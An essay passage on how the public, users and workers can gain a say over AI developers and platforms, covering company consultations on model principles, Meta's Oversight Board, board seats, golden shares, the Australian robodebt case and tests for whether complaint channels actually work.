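In 2023 Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for Claude's "constitution", the list of principles it uses in training. It tried out the results on a research model, and in 2024 it said it had added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets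 out the behavior it wants, and found that the two mostly agreed. It changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

These exercises gave the developers information they might not have had, and the participants risked nothing by being frank. But they did not know one another, had no staff or lawyers, and could not insist on anything. Each company also chose the questions, so people asked how a chatbot should handle a political argument could not reply that the company should delay its next model. Cohen and Suzor see this as a common weakness of company-run consultation, which tends to cover narrow matters late in a product's development. They add that a majority may fail to notice a threat to a minority, so even a perfectly representative sample can approve a rule that badly harms a few people.

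OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how it behaves. That is too much to expect from a survey whose results the company is free to reject. The high level of agreement is also weak evidence that the public is content, because such a document contains many rules that few people would oppose.

In 2009 Facebook let users vote on a change to its policies and said the result would bind the company if 30% of active users took part. That meant 60 million people, but about 600,000 voted. By comparison, Madrid's city council has to consider any proposal that 1% of the city's population supports on its online platform. Facebook's turnout fell short of even that share, which would have been 2 million users. In 2012 Facebook held a vote on whether to end user voting. Roughly 88% of nearly 670,000 voters wanted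 to keep it, but turnout was again far too low, and the company abolished it.

Frey and Schneider wonder whether so few users voted because they were lazy, unaware of the vote, bored by terms of service or unhappy with both choices. Low turnout doesn't prove that people want no say, but anyone who plans to give a billion users a vote should expect most of them not to use it unless they care about what is at stake and think the vote will count.

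### Rulings that bind Meta

Meta's Oversight Board is a rare example of a technology company submitting to outsiders' decisions. Its 21 current members review whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta has to obey their rulings. In one recent case, Meta took down a video by the Taiwanese authorities that warned people about scams, then restored it after the board overruled the removal.

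A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board weighs its merits in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Meta chose many of the first members, though the board now does its own recruiting, and Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. The author says this has not compromised the board's independence, which may be true, but a member is not the best person to judge. The board's broader recommendations don't bind Meta, but a committee tracks what the company does about them and publishes the results, which at least makes ignoring them embarrassing.

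The board can therefore restore a post but cannot stop Meta from changing its whole approach to moderation. When Meta cut back its moderation in the name of free speech, the author could only criticize the decision in public. A similar board for an AI developer might rule that a chatbot had wrongly refused to answer a question or had given a child dangerous advice. It would find it harder to handle a decision to train a more capable model, because that decision harms nobody in particular until something goes wrong. The author accepts that a body that waits for individual cases is too slow for AI, and wants one that can issue guidance before harm occurs.

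A binding power over important decisions would be a stronger check than a promise by the company. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment not to train or release models until it had adequate safety measures. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". People who had relied on the commitment could object but had no power to make the company keep it.

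Boards that can only advise have an even worse record. Cohen and Suzor recount that much of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company failed to consult it about armed drones for schools. Google dissolved an AI ethics council after staff objected to some of the members, and Twitter dissolved its safety council after it changed owners. An adviser whom the company can dismiss has little recourse except her own exit.

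### Seats for users and workers

Users and workers could get a more lasting say if they helped to choose a company's directors. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes that frontier developers set up a rotating council of experts and members of the public, which might hold a seat on the board. Just Security also favors user councils, as one of several checks. A single director can lose every vote, but she can see the papers and ask questions before the board decides. That would give users better information than a survey would, if the company's confidentiality rules let her share it.

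Workers in Germany have had seats on company boards for decades. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, they elect half of the supervisory board, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. The Collective Intelligence Project cites research linking the German system to higher investment and counts this as a benefit. At an AI developer, however, higher investment might mean more data centers and faster training.

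Companies can also give employees a say through special shares. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. If employees own 10% of a company on these terms and everyone else has one vote a share, the employees have about 53% of the votes and would have little need to threaten to resign. But the Collective Intelligence Project warns that employees may lack the information to decide well and can't be relied on to put the public first when they stand to make a fortune. OpenAI's staff had a similar conflict of interest when they forced out its board.

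An outside organization could instead hold a "golden share", which would give it only the right to block certain violations of the company's mission. This comes closest to meeting the four conditions, because the holder would be organized, hard to dismiss and able to compel the company. Its weakness is information, since the holder can't block a reckless training run that it hears about a month later. Anyone negotiating such a share should also ask for advance notice and independent test results.

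Customers can also own a supplier together. Local newspapers formed the Associated Press as a cooperative in the nineteenth century, and regional banks once jointly owned the Visa payment network. A group of hospitals or universities could run a shared AI service in the same way, probably using an open-weight model, because training a frontier model would cost far too much. Members could vote as well as leave. Visa later passed to investors, so the members would need rules that make a sale difficult.

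### People who could not leave a benefits system

The strongest case of voice without exit involved a much simpler technology than frontier AI. From 2016 the Australian government used an automated system, later known as robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$500 every two weeks all year. The government could then demand money from her even though she had reported everything correctly.

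She couldn't take her claim to a different government. Instead, according to Cohen and Suzor, people complained to the department, campaigned on social media and brought a class action. A whistleblower helped start the press coverage, and the ombudsman, several Senate committees and finally a royal commission investigated. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and the next year it said it would repay about A$720 million.

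Schoppa would expect trapped people to organize like this. But the campaign also had courts that could bind the government and investigators who could demand its records, and it still took about three years to get that far. Critics were not fully protected either. In 2017 the department gave a journalist details of one critic's benefit history. Legal routes against private AI developers are often narrower. Cohen and Suzor note that appeals against automated decisions are mostly open only to individuals, that courts may require proof of a concrete injury, and that companies can try to rule out class actions in their terms of service. The current lawsuits against developers will test some of these limits.

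### Designing for both exit and voice

Researchers applied Hirschman's terms to AI systems before chatbots became popular. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) treated the choice between exit and voice as one of the dilemmas designers face when they deploy a system. They wanted designers to keep both open, so that people who stay do so because they expect to be heard rather than because they are stuck.

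They suggested questions for designers to ask about each. On exit, designers should ask whether people can withdraw completely, whether withdrawing is risky, whether there are competing systems, and what happens to people's data afterwards. On voice, designers should ask whether people can turn a concern into a public issue, whether they have regular chances to make proposals, and whether anyone tests their most frequent proposals and tells them the result. If serious disagreement persists, designers should be prepared not to build the system.

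A customer's ability to exit may not protect the people a system affects. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) discussed a dispute that illustrates this in the first version of their paper. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition service to compare photographs of members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs, and got false matches. About 40% of the members falsely matched were people of color. Amazon replied that the group had set the confidence threshold too low for such a sensitive task. When the police use such a service, they are the customer, and a person it wrongly identifies has no account to cancel. Several American cities responded to public concern by banning their own agencies from using face recognition. In 2020, amid nationwide protests against police violence, Amazon stopped selling the service to the police.

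These are good questions that an assessor can ask any developer. But Dobbe and colleagues write for people who already want to do the right thing, and their framework does not penalize a company that answers badly.

### Signs that a channel only absorbs complaints

Some channels make people feel heard without changing anything. Frey and Schneider describe buttons for liking a post or muting a user as "pressure valves", because they alter what one person sees but don't commit the platform to anything. The thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer is similar. The developer may use the ratings to train its next model, but the user never finds out whether her rating made a difference or how many others had the same complaint.

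A good first test of a voice channel is to find out what happened to ten serious complaints from a year ago. A channel with real influence should leave a record of dates, decisions, reasons, and changes that the company would not otherwise have made. If the company can produce only the number of people who took part, the channel probably exists to take in complaints without acting on them. A second test is whether the channel has led to a decision that cost the company money or delayed a product. A body that has won many small corrections but never a decision of that kind may have learned which subjects to avoid.

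Outsiders can learn a good deal from the rules before anyone complains. It is a bad sign if the company alone sets the agenda, can dismiss the members, or requires a turnout that no vote has come close to reaching. It is also a bad sign if the system handles every complaint separately and confidentially, because people with the same problem can't find each other. Cohen and Suzor suggest public databases of incidents, which would let outsiders spot patterns and help those affected organize.

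The number of complaints can fall because problems have been solved or because people have given up. Gans and colleagues found that customers who got a reply from an airline were more likely to tweet at it again, so a channel that works may attract more complaints. Asking people who have used the channel whether they would use it again is a better guide to how well it works than counting complaints.
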